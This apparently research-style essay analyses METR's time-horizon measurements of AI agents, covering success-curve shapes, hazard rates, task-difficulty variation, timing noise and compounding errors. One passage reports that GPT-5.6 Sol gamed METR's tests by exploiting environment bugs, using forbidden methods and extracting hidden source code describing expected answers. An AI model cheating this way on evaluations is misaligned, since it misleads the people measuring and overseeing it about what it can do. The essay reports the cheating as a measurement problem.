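| Log-logistic, METR's standard | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| Log-logistic capped at 99.5% | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 17 min | 0.11 |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 8 min | 0.10 |
| Log-logistic with one slope for all models | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 36 min | 0.19 |

The Weibull and the standard log-logistic give nearly the same horizons, as Hamilton's results suggest. The ratio in the Weibull row corresponds to a κ of about 0.5, which is below both Ord's 0.6 and the range Hamilton gave for leading models.

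Across all the methods, reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. These changes are large, but sampling error is larger. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as 5 to 66 hours.

A handful of tasks can also affect the estimated horizon more than the shape of the curve does. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, about 15% of the suite, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine-learning research problems on which the model did unusually well. It succeeded on every attempt at one problem that Opus 4.5 had never solved. METR found no sign that the model had memorised the answers.

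### Failures on very easy tasks

Strong agents occasionally fail tasks that take a person a minute or two. A log-logistic curve steep enough to match their results on long tasks gives such failures a probability close to zero, and the usual way of fitting a curve severely penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong.

Maximum likelihood fitting chooses the curve that makes the observed results most probable. Each result adds a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the curve gave it. A failure on a task where the curve put success at 50% adds 0.69. If the curve put success at 99.9%, the same failure adds 6.9, as much as ten failures at 50%. Making the whole curve shallower reduces such a penalty with the least increase in the others. This lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon, the latter because there are no tasks above 30 hours to keep the far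 end of the curve low.

METR demonstrated the effect by changing every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success and fitting the curve again. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to a little over 2 hours.

These failures also provide much of the evidence against a constant hazard for Opus 4.6. Its 80% horizon is a tenth of its 50% horizon in the real data, but nearly a quarter in the altered data. An agent with a constant hazard and a small chance of failing any task, regardless of length, could therefore appear to have a steadily falling hazard.

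The 99.5% cap was one attempt to allow for such an agent. METR based it loosely on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 or 200 attempts. The cap raised the ratio only from 0.10 to 0.11, so if a fixed risk is the explanation, that risk must be larger than 0.5%. It matters in practice which account is right, because an engineer might be able to find and remove the cause of random slips on easy tasks, and the agent would then be close to Ord's original model.

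### One slope for every model

METR tested how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to. It repeatedly removed one family of similar tasks from a model's results, fitted the curve to the remaining tasks, and compared the curve's predictions with the model's actual results on the removed family. Removing single tasks would have been too lenient a test, because a model's results on the rest of a family can indicate how it did on the removed task.

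The log-logistic with a single slope shared by all the models predicted best on both of METR's measures of error. In this version, only the 50% horizon differed between models. METR had first tried moving each model's slope part of the way towards the average, and the predictions kept improving the further it moved them. The Weibull, the standard log-logistic and one of the smoothing methods performed similarly to each other and slightly worse than the shared-slope version.

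METR's explanation is that a slope fitted to a single model depends on a few surprising results, such as failures on easy tasks, and the resulting noise outweighs any real differences between models. A shared slope averages these surprises over all the models. Agents may still have different slopes, but METR has too little data to measure the differences usefully.

Fithian and his co-author, Drew Nguyen, repeated the comparison with 26 AI systems, and the shared slope did better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. They then let the shared curve bend to fit the data, and it scored better on all 12, although some of the improvements were small compared with the uncertainty. METR had previously tried giving each model its own flexible curve, which did not help. Together, these results suggest that much of the curve's shape comes from the tasks, or from something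 all the agents have in common, rather than from individual agents.

The same result casts doubt on differences like the one that puzzled Ord. With a shared slope, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, about 0.19 in METR's fit. Opus 4.5's departure from that ratio would then be mostly noise. A shared slope is also consistent with Hamilton finding no link between κ and capability. METR does not describe a Weibull with a shared κ, so its comparison doesn't show whether the log-logistic would still fit better if each curve had a shared shape parameter.

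Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curve also showed that the exponential, Weibull and log-logistic curves all fail to follow the plateau between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks hardly get harder for AI systems. When the fitted curve could follow the plateau, the 50% horizons of some systems moved outside METR's original 95% intervals. A κ below 1 may therefore reflect an average over a hazard that almost disappears for a while and then returns, rather than a hazard that declines smoothly.

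### Testing the half-life model on recent agents

If an agent's hazard rate is constant, its 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR estimates both horizons from a log-logistic curve, which would distort this ratio even for an agent with a constant hazard rate.

The distortion is limited. For an agent with a constant hazard, doubling the length of a very short task roughly doubles the failure rate and halves the odds of success. On longer tasks, doubling the length cuts the odds by more than half. A log-logistic curve fitted to plenty of results from this agent would therefore have a β of at least 1, and an 80% horizon at least a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. If the measured ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is well below 0.25, that is evidence against a constant hazard, but a ratio between 0.25 and 0.32 is not.

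The table applies this to METR's published estimates. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5, as relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The o3 horizon is somewhat shorter than the one Kwa and colleagues gave. The last column shows the κ of a Weibull with the same two horizons.

| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Matching κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
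| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at most 0.19 | at most 0.69 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Ord used as his example, is the only agent at the limit of 0.25. The others are below it, and the two Opus models are far below. The half-life model looks worse on the other agents than on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

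The table is poor evidence of a trend in κ, although κ falls from 0.83 to 0.49 as agents improve. The first four rows predate METR's correction, so their ratios are too low by varying amounts. Failures on easy tasks flatten the curves of the strongest agents most, and noise in the human times flattens every agent's curve. Mythos Preview also does not fit the trend if its 50% horizon is near 16 hours.

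Mythos Preview is a weak test of whether the hazard is constant, because METR has many tasks near its 80% horizon but few near its 50% horizon. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, and METR attaches a warning to every measurement above that length. The interval for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. Given its 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, a constant hazard would put the 50% horizon at 9.6 hours, which is inside the interval. At 55 hours, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon would be 0.06. The calculation is rough, since any error in the fitted curve would move both horizons together, but it is enough to show that this one agent cannot settle whether the hazard is constant.

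The data for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June 2026, are even less informative. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task rules forbade. The Decoder reports that the estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored those runs. METR considers none of these values a reliable measure of what the model can do.

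Cheating affects the shape of the curve as well as its position. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Copying an answer may take no longer on a task that would take a person 20 hours than on one that would take 20 minutes. If such runs count as successes, the curve will fall more slowly on long tasks than the agent's real success rate does.

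## Unequal difficulty among tasks of the same length

Two tasks that each take a person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. One may be routine edits that it nearly always gets right, while the other depends on a tool it never learned to use. If every length has a mixture of easy and hard tasks, the success curve can have a falling hazard even though the agent never becomes less likely to fail as a run continues.

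### Two kinds of task

Suppose half the tasks at every length are hard, with a hazard of 0.1 per minute of human time, and half are easy, with a hazard of 0.001. Both hazards are constant, so the agent completes a hard task of t minutes with probability e^(−0.1t) and an easy one with probability e^(−0.001t). The success rate for the whole suite at each length is the average of these two probabilities. The last column of the table shows an agent with a single constant hazard and the same success rate at 60 minutes.

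| Task length (skilled-human time) | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | Average | Single constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 37% | 99% | 68% | 88% |
| 60 minutes | 0.2% | 94% | 47% | 47% |
| 120 minutes | under 0.001% | 89% | 44% | 22% |
| 240 minutes | under 0.001% | 79% | 39% | 5% |

Doubling the length from 60 to 120 minutes lowers the agent's average success rate by only three percentage points, because it was already failing nearly all the hard tasks at 60. Its remaining successes are on easy tasks, where an extra hour adds little risk. The hazard rate calculated from the average success rate starts at about 0.05 per minute and drops to 0.0013 by 60 minutes, even though the hazard rate within each task is constant.

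This imaginary agent has a 50% horizon of 34 minutes and an 80% horizon of 5 minutes. A Weibull curve through those two points has a κ of 0.59, close to the 0.6 that Ord gave for real agents. That match is a coincidence, but the example shows that κ can be well below 1 even if the hazard stays constant during a run.

Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper on half-lives. He wrote that if some tasks are easier per minute than others, the curve for the whole suite averages several exponentials, so every task could have a constant hazard even if the suite's curve doesn't show one. He did not repeat the caveat in February 2026, when he accepted Hamilton's finding that κ was below 1 for every model.

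The footnote refers to *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023), an earlier paper about the tendency of things that have lasted a long time, such as books in print, to last a long time more. The paper shows that a mixture of constant hazards is enough to produce this effect. Any one radioactive isotope has a constant chance of decaying each minute, but a mixture of isotopes decays more and more slowly as the short-lived ones disappear. *A Compounded Probability Model for Decreasing Hazard and its Inferential Properties* (2020) credits the idea to a 1963 paper by Proschan.

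Ord also shows that a mixture can have a falling hazard even when every member's hazard is rising. This requires that the members' hazards rise no faster than a power of time and that some of them are close to zero. An agent could therefore become more error-prone during every run while its success curve looked like that of an agent becoming less so. Suppose the hazards in the example rose steadily with time, so that the agent completed 96% of easy tasks at 60 minutes, 85% at 120, and almost none of the hard ones at either length. The average success rate would fall from 48% to 43%, whereas under a constant hazard it would fall to 23%.

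### How much variation would it take?

Real tasks would have a range of hazards rather than two. Let λ be the average hazard across tasks of a given length, and let θ be the variance of the hazards divided by λ². If θ is 0, all the tasks are equally risky per minute. If it is 1, the standard deviation of the hazards equals their average. When the hazards follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that cannot be negative, the success curve is

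S(t) = (1 + θλt)^(−1/θ).

The formula follows from the gamma density, which is a constant times h^(a−1) × e^(−bh), where h is a task's hazard, a = 1/θ and b = 1/(θλ). The chance of completing a task with hazard h is e^(−ht). Multiplying the density by this chance changes b to b + t in the exponent, and the area under the resulting curve, [b/(b + t)]^a, is the average success rate. Substituting for a and b gives the formula.

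The hazard rate of this curve is λ/(1 + θλt), which starts at the average hazard and falls as tasks get longer. As θ approaches 0, the curve becomes the exponential e^(−λt). When θ is 1, the curve is 1/(1 + λt), which is METR's log-logistic with a β of 1. METR's curve can therefore arise from tasks that each have a constant hazard.

| θ | Standard deviation of hazards divided by their average | 80% horizon divided by 50% horizon | Success at twice the 50% horizon | Success at four times the 50% horizon |
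|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 25% | 6% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 33% | 20% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.19 | 38% | 28% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.10 | 42% | 36% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's published horizons have a ratio of 0.25, which corresponds to a θ of 1. METR's curve with one slope for all models has a ratio of 0.19, or a θ of 2, and Claude Opus 4.6's own curve has a ratio of 0.10, or a θ of 4. These amounts of variation are not extreme. But the same ratios would result if all tasks of a given length were equally difficult and the agent's risk of failure actually fell as it worked.

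Success on very long tasks depends on how many tasks have a hazard near zero. In the example with two kinds of task, no hazard is below 0.001 per minute, so beyond about an hour the average success rate declines exponentially with a half-life of 693 minutes. A gamma distribution includes hazards arbitrarily close to zero, and its success curve never becomes exponential. Extrapolating to month-long tasks requires knowing which distribution of hazards is more realistic, and the data contain no tasks long enough to tell.

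### Estimating difficulty from the agents' results

In METR's repeated runs, GPT-5 passed some tasks near its 50% horizon every time and failed others every time, so difficulty almost certainly varies among tasks of similar length. Kwa and colleagues also observed that tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for models. They are therefore less confident in any one model's horizon than in the trend, because a suite that happened to contain easy tasks would raise every model's horizon together.

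The February 2026 LessWrong post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* quantifies how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. It uses item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who may have faced easier or harder questions. Each student has an ability, and each question has a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones. "What is 3 × 2?" discriminates badly because everybody gets it right, whereas a simple proof separates students who can write proofs from those who can't. The post treats AI models as the students and METR's tasks as the questions, and estimates all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together.

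A task's difficulty in this model combines a part that rises linearly with the logarithm of human time and a random part, positive or negative, that human time does not explain. METR's standard curve has no random part, so under it, all one-hour tasks are equally hard.

One standard deviation of unexplained difficulty was equivalent to a 4.7-fold change in task length. For an agent, a one-hour task that is one standard deviation harder than average is as hard as an average task of 4 hours 42 minutes, and one that is one standard deviation easier is as hard as an average task of 13 minutes. If the unexplained difficulty follows a bell curve, about a third of one-hour tasks fall outside this range.

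This variation is large enough to explain the shape of the success curve. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, and a task one standard deviation harder than average has 4.7 times the hazard of an average one. The 80% horizon would then be about 0.18 times the 50% horizon, close to the 0.19 from METR's shared-slope fit. The agreement is only suggestive, because the analyst assumed an S-shaped curve for each task rather than a constant hazard, and because the 4.7 includes errors in the human times. Even so, it makes the explanation in Ord's footnote a serious alternative to the view that an agent's hazard falls as it works through a task.

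Part of the unexplained difficulty may come from fitting a straight line, which would be systematically wrong for some tasks if it ran through the plateau that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. However, the analyst saw little curvature, and *BRIDGE* (2026), which applies a similar model to several benchmarks, also reports a straight-line relationship. Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible model lets whole families of similar tasks be harder or easier than their length suggests, and lets the spread in difficulty vary with task length. It also allows a task to be unusually hard for one agent but not for others, so a single difficulty score cannot fully predict which agents will pass.

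### Typical and marginal horizons

An 80% horizon can mean two things when tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The typical horizon is the length at which an agent would complete a task of average difficulty 80% of the time. The marginal horizon is the length at which it would succeed in 80% of attempts at tasks drawn at random from those of that length. A manager handing over a random assortment of one-hour jobs needs the marginal horizon.

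The two horizons are equal at 50%, where easy tasks raise the average success rate as much as hard ones lower it. At 80%, the marginal horizon is shorter because hard tasks pull the average down. An easy task can raise an 80% chance of success by at most 20 percentage points, while a hard one can lower it by up to 80.

The analyst estimated a typical 80% horizon of about 21 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR's published figure was 15 minutes. The analyst concluded that METR was reporting roughly the typical horizon and overstating what models could do at 80% reliability roughly tenfold.

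Thomas Kwa of METR disagreed in the comments. He argued that METR's result should be closer to the marginal horizon because METR fits its curve to every run on every task near a given length, including the unusually hard tasks. METR could not compute a typical horizon because it never calculates which tasks are of average difficulty. For the latest model in the analysis, which Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, the typical horizon was around 110 minutes, METR's figure was 42 minutes and the marginal horizon was 5 minutes. Kwa could not tell why the marginal horizon was so low. He expected that removing errors in the human times would raise METR's figure to the true marginal horizon, and that the typical horizon would be higher still.

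Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed that the marginal horizon was the right one to report. But his own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons for recent AI models that were about twice METR's, though the differences were mostly within the margins of uncertainty. He suspected that the analyst had mistaken errors in measuring task length for differences in difficulty. Barry handled the tasks with estimated lengths separately, whereas the analyst pooled them with the rest, so any error in an estimate counted as unexplained difficulty.

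The analyst thought this would explain the short marginal horizons and withdrew the claim that METR computes a typical horizon, but also doubted that METR's method captures the marginal horizon. The analyst added that because the public table records only one time per task, any model of the errors would depend heavily on prior assumptions.

Kwa and Barry make the stronger argument. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was near METR's estimate of 59 minutes, a 4.7-fold spread in difficulty would reduce its 80% horizon from 21 minutes to roughly 10. Something else must therefore account for most of the drop to 48 seconds. Variation in the tasks' discrimination may be responsible, since Barry noted that it adds uncertainty that the horizon estimate has to include.

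As a more direct check, one of the methods METR used in March 2026 smoothed the success rates of tasks of similar length without assuming a formula, which comes close to measuring marginal success. It put Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about 1 hour 7 minutes, almost the same as the 1 hour 10 minutes from METR's standard curve. A tenfold overstatement should have shown up in this comparison. However, the check covers only one model, which is newer than those in the dispute.

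### Noise in the measured lengths

In his March 2026 note for METR, Barry tried to measure the errors in human time. He compared different people's times on the same tasks and found that about 80% of individual times were within a factor of 3 of the task's true length. He also compared researchers' estimates with the times people later took, and about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4 of those times.

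Averaging several attempts reduces the error. In Barry's model, the geometric mean of four successful attempts has an 80% chance of being within a factor of about 1.7 of the true value. But many tasks have fewer than four successful attempts, and most of the longest tasks have only an estimated time. Extreme errors may also be more common than Barry assumed. Korenblit, a data science student who analysed METR's raw times, found more of them than a lognormal distribution predicts, especially among slow times.

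Errors in the recorded task times flatten the success curve. Suppose a task takes two hours, but the only contractor who finished it was unusually quick and took 40 minutes. An agent that fails it is counted as failing a 40-minute task, where its success rate should be high, and this lowers its 80% horizon. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, so an agent that completes a task recorded as 20 hours may have done only 10 hours' work. This raises the 50% horizons of the strongest agents, which are close to the lengths of the longest tasks in the suite.

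Barry first capped task lengths at 8 hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%. He then used SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), which adds random errors of increasing size to the task lengths, measures how the horizons change, and extrapolates backwards to estimate the horizons without errors. The table gives his results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Curve | 50% horizon, adjusted for noise | 80% horizon, adjusted for noise | Ratio before adjustment | Ratio after adjustment |
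|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic, METR's standard | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Log-logistic capped at 99.5% | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 25 min | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 14 min | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Log-logistic with one slope for all models | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The adjusted Weibull horizons correspond to a κ of about 0.66, up from 0.5. Noise may therefore explain a good part, but not all, of Opus 4.6's apparent departure from a constant hazard. It also seems to explain much of the disagreement between the curves, since their adjusted 50% horizons are all within about an hour of one another.

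The extrapolation is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much noise as he thought the data already contained, the 50% horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes rose by 150%. He thought the correct adjustment to frontier models' 50% horizons could be anywhere from no change to a 60% cut. For 80% horizons, his best guess was an increase of about 20%, with anything from 0 to 50% possible.

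Tasks of the same length would still differ in difficulty even if they were timed more accurately. If every task length in METR's suite were a researcher's estimate, errors of the size Barry measured would account for a little under half of the variance in difficulty that the analyst could not explain. One standard deviation of the remaining variation would still be equivalent to about a threefold change in task length. Most lengths come from people's actual times, which are more accurate than estimates, so the real differences are probably larger.

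### Running the same task at several lengths

In the paper on the Lindy effect, Ord notes that repeated experiments on a single object could distinguish a mixture of constant hazards from a hazard that really falls. METR's repeated runs cannot do this, because each task has only one length. The runs can show that one task is harder than another, but not when during a run the agent is most likely to fail.

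A better experiment would lengthen a task without making its steps harder. In the invoice job, a researcher could draw 100, 200 or 400 invoices from the same pile and run the agent many times at each size. If the agent passes 80% of the runs with 100 invoices, a constant hazard predicts 64% with 200 and 41% with 400. A falling hazard with a κ of 0.6 predicts 71% and 60%. If the 80% were known exactly, about 53 runs with 400 invoices would be enough to distinguish the two predictions at 5% significance and 80% power.

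The researcher would then repeat the experiment with harder piles, such as handwritten invoices or invoices in several currencies. If unequal difficulty fully explains the falling hazard, each pile will have its own exponential curve, and the hazard will fall only when the results are pooled. If agents become less likely to fail as they work, the hazard will also fall within each pile.

Studying tasks that are risky mainly at the start would need a different design. In munge_data, an agent that misreads the conversion rules will fail however few files it has to convert, while one that reads them correctly may convert hundreds. A researcher could keep the rules the same and vary only the number of files. Some runs would fail even at the shortest length, but the success rate would then stay nearly level as files were added. This would show a real decline in risk during the run, which a task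 made only of identical steps would not reveal.

Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiments come close to the invoice design, because the steps do not get harder as the task gets longer.

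## Errors that make later errors more likely

An agent that enters a wrong amount in the ledger has to keep working from a ledger with a mistake in it. If its training included few ledgers like that, it may handle the next invoice worse than the last. Robotics researchers studied this problem before anyone built agents from language models, and found that in the worst case the damage grows with the square of the task's length.

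### Copying an expert

In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying recordings of an expert, such as a person steering a car in a racing game. The recordings mostly show the car in the middle of the track. Once the car drifts towards the edge, the program is in a situation the expert never got into, so it steers badly and the car drifts further.

Suppose the program chooses a different action from the expert's in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert encounters, and that each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved in 2010 that over T steps, the program's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. Averaged over the T steps, the probability that the program makes its first mistake at a given step is at most ε. It may then receive the full penalty at every remaining step, for at most T steps. Summing over the T steps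 at which the first mistake could happen gives T × ε × T.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, so in some problems the cost does grow with the square of the length. They also prove a milder bound of uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the program gets itself into and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after it. If the expert could get the car back on course within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to length. Their training method, DAgger, lets the program drive, asks the expert what to do in the situations that result, and adds the answers to the training data.

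### Expected cost and flawless runs

The square law describes the expected number of wrong steps in a run, not the chance of a run without mistakes. In the table, a program has a 0.1% risk of going wrong at each step. In one version, a mistake spoils only the step where it happens, while in the other it also makes every later step wrong.

| Steps | Expected wrong steps if each mistake spoils one step | Expected wrong steps if the first mistake spoils all later ones | Chance of a flawless run in either version |
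|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 90% |
| 200 | 0.2 | 19 | 82% |
| 400 | 0.4 | 71 | 67% |

Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of wrong steps in the second version. The chance of a flawless run is still the same in both versions, because compounding begins only after the first error.

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) use the same distinction to weaken the older result. They show that the extra penalty is at most R × ρ, where R is the largest possible penalty for a whole run and ρ is the chance that the run departs from the expert's actions at least once. Because the program and the expert act identically until the first departure, ρ is the same whichever is in control.

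They then consider a program trained with the logarithmic loss, the usual objective for language models, which penalises giving a low probability to the action the expert took. With this training, ρ has an upper limit that depends on the number of demonstrations and on how many different policies the program could have learned, but not directly on the length of the task. R is 1 for a task scored pass or fail, so longer tasks need not require more demonstrations. If every step is scored separately, the number of demonstrations required grows in proportion to the task's length rather than to its square.

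The result holds only if the imitator can represent the expert's behaviour and uses the same parameters at every step. The expert must also always act the same way in the same situation. If it sometimes acts at random, the error can again grow with the square of the task's length. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the imitator did no worse on longer runs. Their results for text generation were similar but less clear.

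The demonstrations in this theory are also as long as the program's test runs. An agent doing a week's work may have trained only on much shorter jobs, and the theorem gives no guarantee for that case. Developers also train current agents not only by imitation but by reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for the outcome of its own actions.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, extended the older bound to language models, which learn from text written by people but must continue text they have written themselves. They gave a small version of GPT-2 about 20,000 prompts and let it continue each one up to a total of 512 tokens. Their stand-in for the expert was a GPT-2 model they had trained further on Wikipedia text, and they measured error as the gap between the two models' next-token probabilities.

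One study of GPT-2, an old model, describes the growth of accumulated error as near-quadratic, but the error was modest in size. It was 61% higher than it would have been without compounding when GPT-2 always wrote its most likely next token, and 39% higher when GPT-2 sampled its tokens at random. Both figures are far below the theory's worst case, in which a 512-token text would accumulate 512 times as much error as it would without compounding.

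### Accuracy falls during a run

Sinha and colleagues built the running-total task to rule out two other causes of failure on long tasks, missing knowledge and bad planning. They gave each model a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to the total. The list supplied the knowledge the model needed, and the word at each turn determined which number to add, so the model didn't have to plan.

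They first tested open Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning beforehand. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake, which implies an average accuracy below 95.5% per turn.

Nearly all the models could do a single step, but the larger ones stayed accurate for many more steps than the smaller ones. When Sinha and colleagues tested looking up numbers and adding pairs of numbers separately, the models did both easily. The errors appeared when a model had to look up numbers while keeping a running total.

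Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong. An old mistake therefore did not by itself make later turns count as wrong, so the falling accuracy means the model made new mistakes at a higher rate as the run went on.

### Separating past errors from context length

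Two explanations were obvious. The model's context grows with every turn, and language models often become less accurate as their context gets longer. The context also fills with the model's own mistakes, and a model trained to continue text plausibly may continue a series of wrong answers with another.

To separate the effect of earlier errors from that of context length, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The context length stayed about the same. If length were the only problem, accuracy would not depend on whether the earlier answers were right.

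Both explanations were partly correct. Even when the history contained no errors, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length mattered. But accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that it has the same source as the useful ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

Even the larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, became less accurate when their history contained errors. All three have more than 200 billion parameters, and they were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when their history was correct.

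Letting models reason before each answer made more difference than size. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, trained with reinforcement learning, in which they write out their reasoning before answering. With this mode enabled, they were as accurate after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct history. Asking Gemma3 models to think step by step did not have this effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may weaken a model's tendency to continue a pattern, or that it may help that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. They also noticed that the thinking models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

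That last observation limits how widely the result applies. In the running-total task, a model can ignore its old answers and recompute the total from the words, which are still in its context. A programming agent that misread a specification an hour ago has since written files that depend on the misreading, and it can't ignore those files without abandoning the work.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. They read other researchers' notes on failed runs from three benchmarks and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require browsing and other tools), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based world). This is only weak evidence that earlier errors caused later ones, because an agent that repeats a mistake may be copying its earlier behavior or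 may not know what else to try, and the notes don't show which.

A separate test measured the longest list of words that each model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, answering without any written reasoning, managed no more than six. If errors were independent and the error rate constant, GPT-5's result would mean one error in about 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet's one in about 1,900. But a model that answers once has no earlier answers to condition on, so these results are little evidence of whether it would stay accurate over thousands of separate turns.

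### What self-conditioning does to a success curve

Sinha and colleagues count a run as successful only if it has no mistakes, so their own measure of success cannot detect self-conditioning. A run that is still flawless has no earlier errors that could make later ones more likely. Any rise in its risk of error must come from something else, such as the growing context.

Self-conditioning matters when an agent can make some mistakes and still complete the task. Suppose an agent has a 1% error rate at each step and fails the task on its second mistake. The last column of the table shows what happens if the first mistake raises the error rate to 5%.

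| Steps | No mistakes | At most one mistake, error rate stays at 1% | At most one mistake, error rate rises to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 98% | 93% |
| 100 | 37% | 74% | 46% |
| 300 | 5% | 20% | 6% |

Allowing one mistake doubles the steady agent's chance of completing 100 steps. It helps the self-conditioning agent much less, and hardly at all at 300 steps, because a second mistake usually follows the first.

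In both columns, the hazard rate rises with length because a very short run has almost no time for two mistakes. METR's success curves have a falling hazard, even though most METR tasks tolerate mistakes. Self-conditioning may be weak on those tasks, or agents may repair errors before they spread. Differences in difficulty between tasks may also hide the effect, as they can hide any hazard that rises within runs.

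### Mittal's geometric law

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, reports both a constant-hazard law and evidence that agents get worse during a run. The study covers 10,664 runs by nine models, from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to DeepSeek-V3, all released in 2024 or 2025. In three of its four kinds of task, the model receives a series of operations and has to keep several account balances, track one variable among distractors, or edit a short piece of text. In the fourth, ToolQA, the agent uses a tool to follow a hidden chain one link at a time. It cannot plan its route because each link reveals only the next.

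Mittal fitted three shapes to each of the 36 combinations of model and task: a geometric decline, a sudden threshold and a straight line. The geometric decline, rᴴ, is the constant-hazard model with a step accuracy of r over H steps. It scored best in 28 cases on a standard criterion that rewards good fit and penalises extra parameters.

This shows only that the geometric curve usually fitted better than two alternatives, and it may still have fitted poorly. Neither alternative was a smooth curve with a rising or falling hazard, such as a Weibull. Mittal's ToolQA results allow a direct check, because under a geometric law the success rate at eight steps determines the rates at four and 16. The table compares those predicted rates with the observed ones for the four models that passed at least 90% of four-step runs.

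| Model | Observed at 8 steps | Implied at 4 steps | Observed at 4 steps | Implied at 16 steps | Observed at 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 45% | 100% | 4% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 82% | 93% | 44% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 93% | 100% | 75% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67% | 82% | 100% | 44% | 27% |

All four models did better at four steps than the law implies, and three of them did worse at 16. The reported percentages are consistent with 15 runs at each length, so chance could explain some of the gaps, but it is a poor explanation for GPT-4o-mini. Its percentages would correspond to 3 passes in 15 runs at eight steps and 15 in 15 at four. Even if its true success rate at eight steps were 45%, the top of the 95% interval, the law would imply 67% at four steps, and a model with that rate would pass all 15 runs in only about one set of 15 in 400. On this task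 at least, the stronger models' success rates started high and then dropped more steeply than a constant error rate could produce.

Some of Mittal's summaries also don't match the ToolQA table. Mittal writes that eight of the nine models solved the two-step task almost perfectly, but the table shows seven. Mittal also writes that success falls steadily with length, but Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 7% at four steps (1 pass in 15) to 33% at 16 steps (5 in 15). That rise may be noise, given the small samples.

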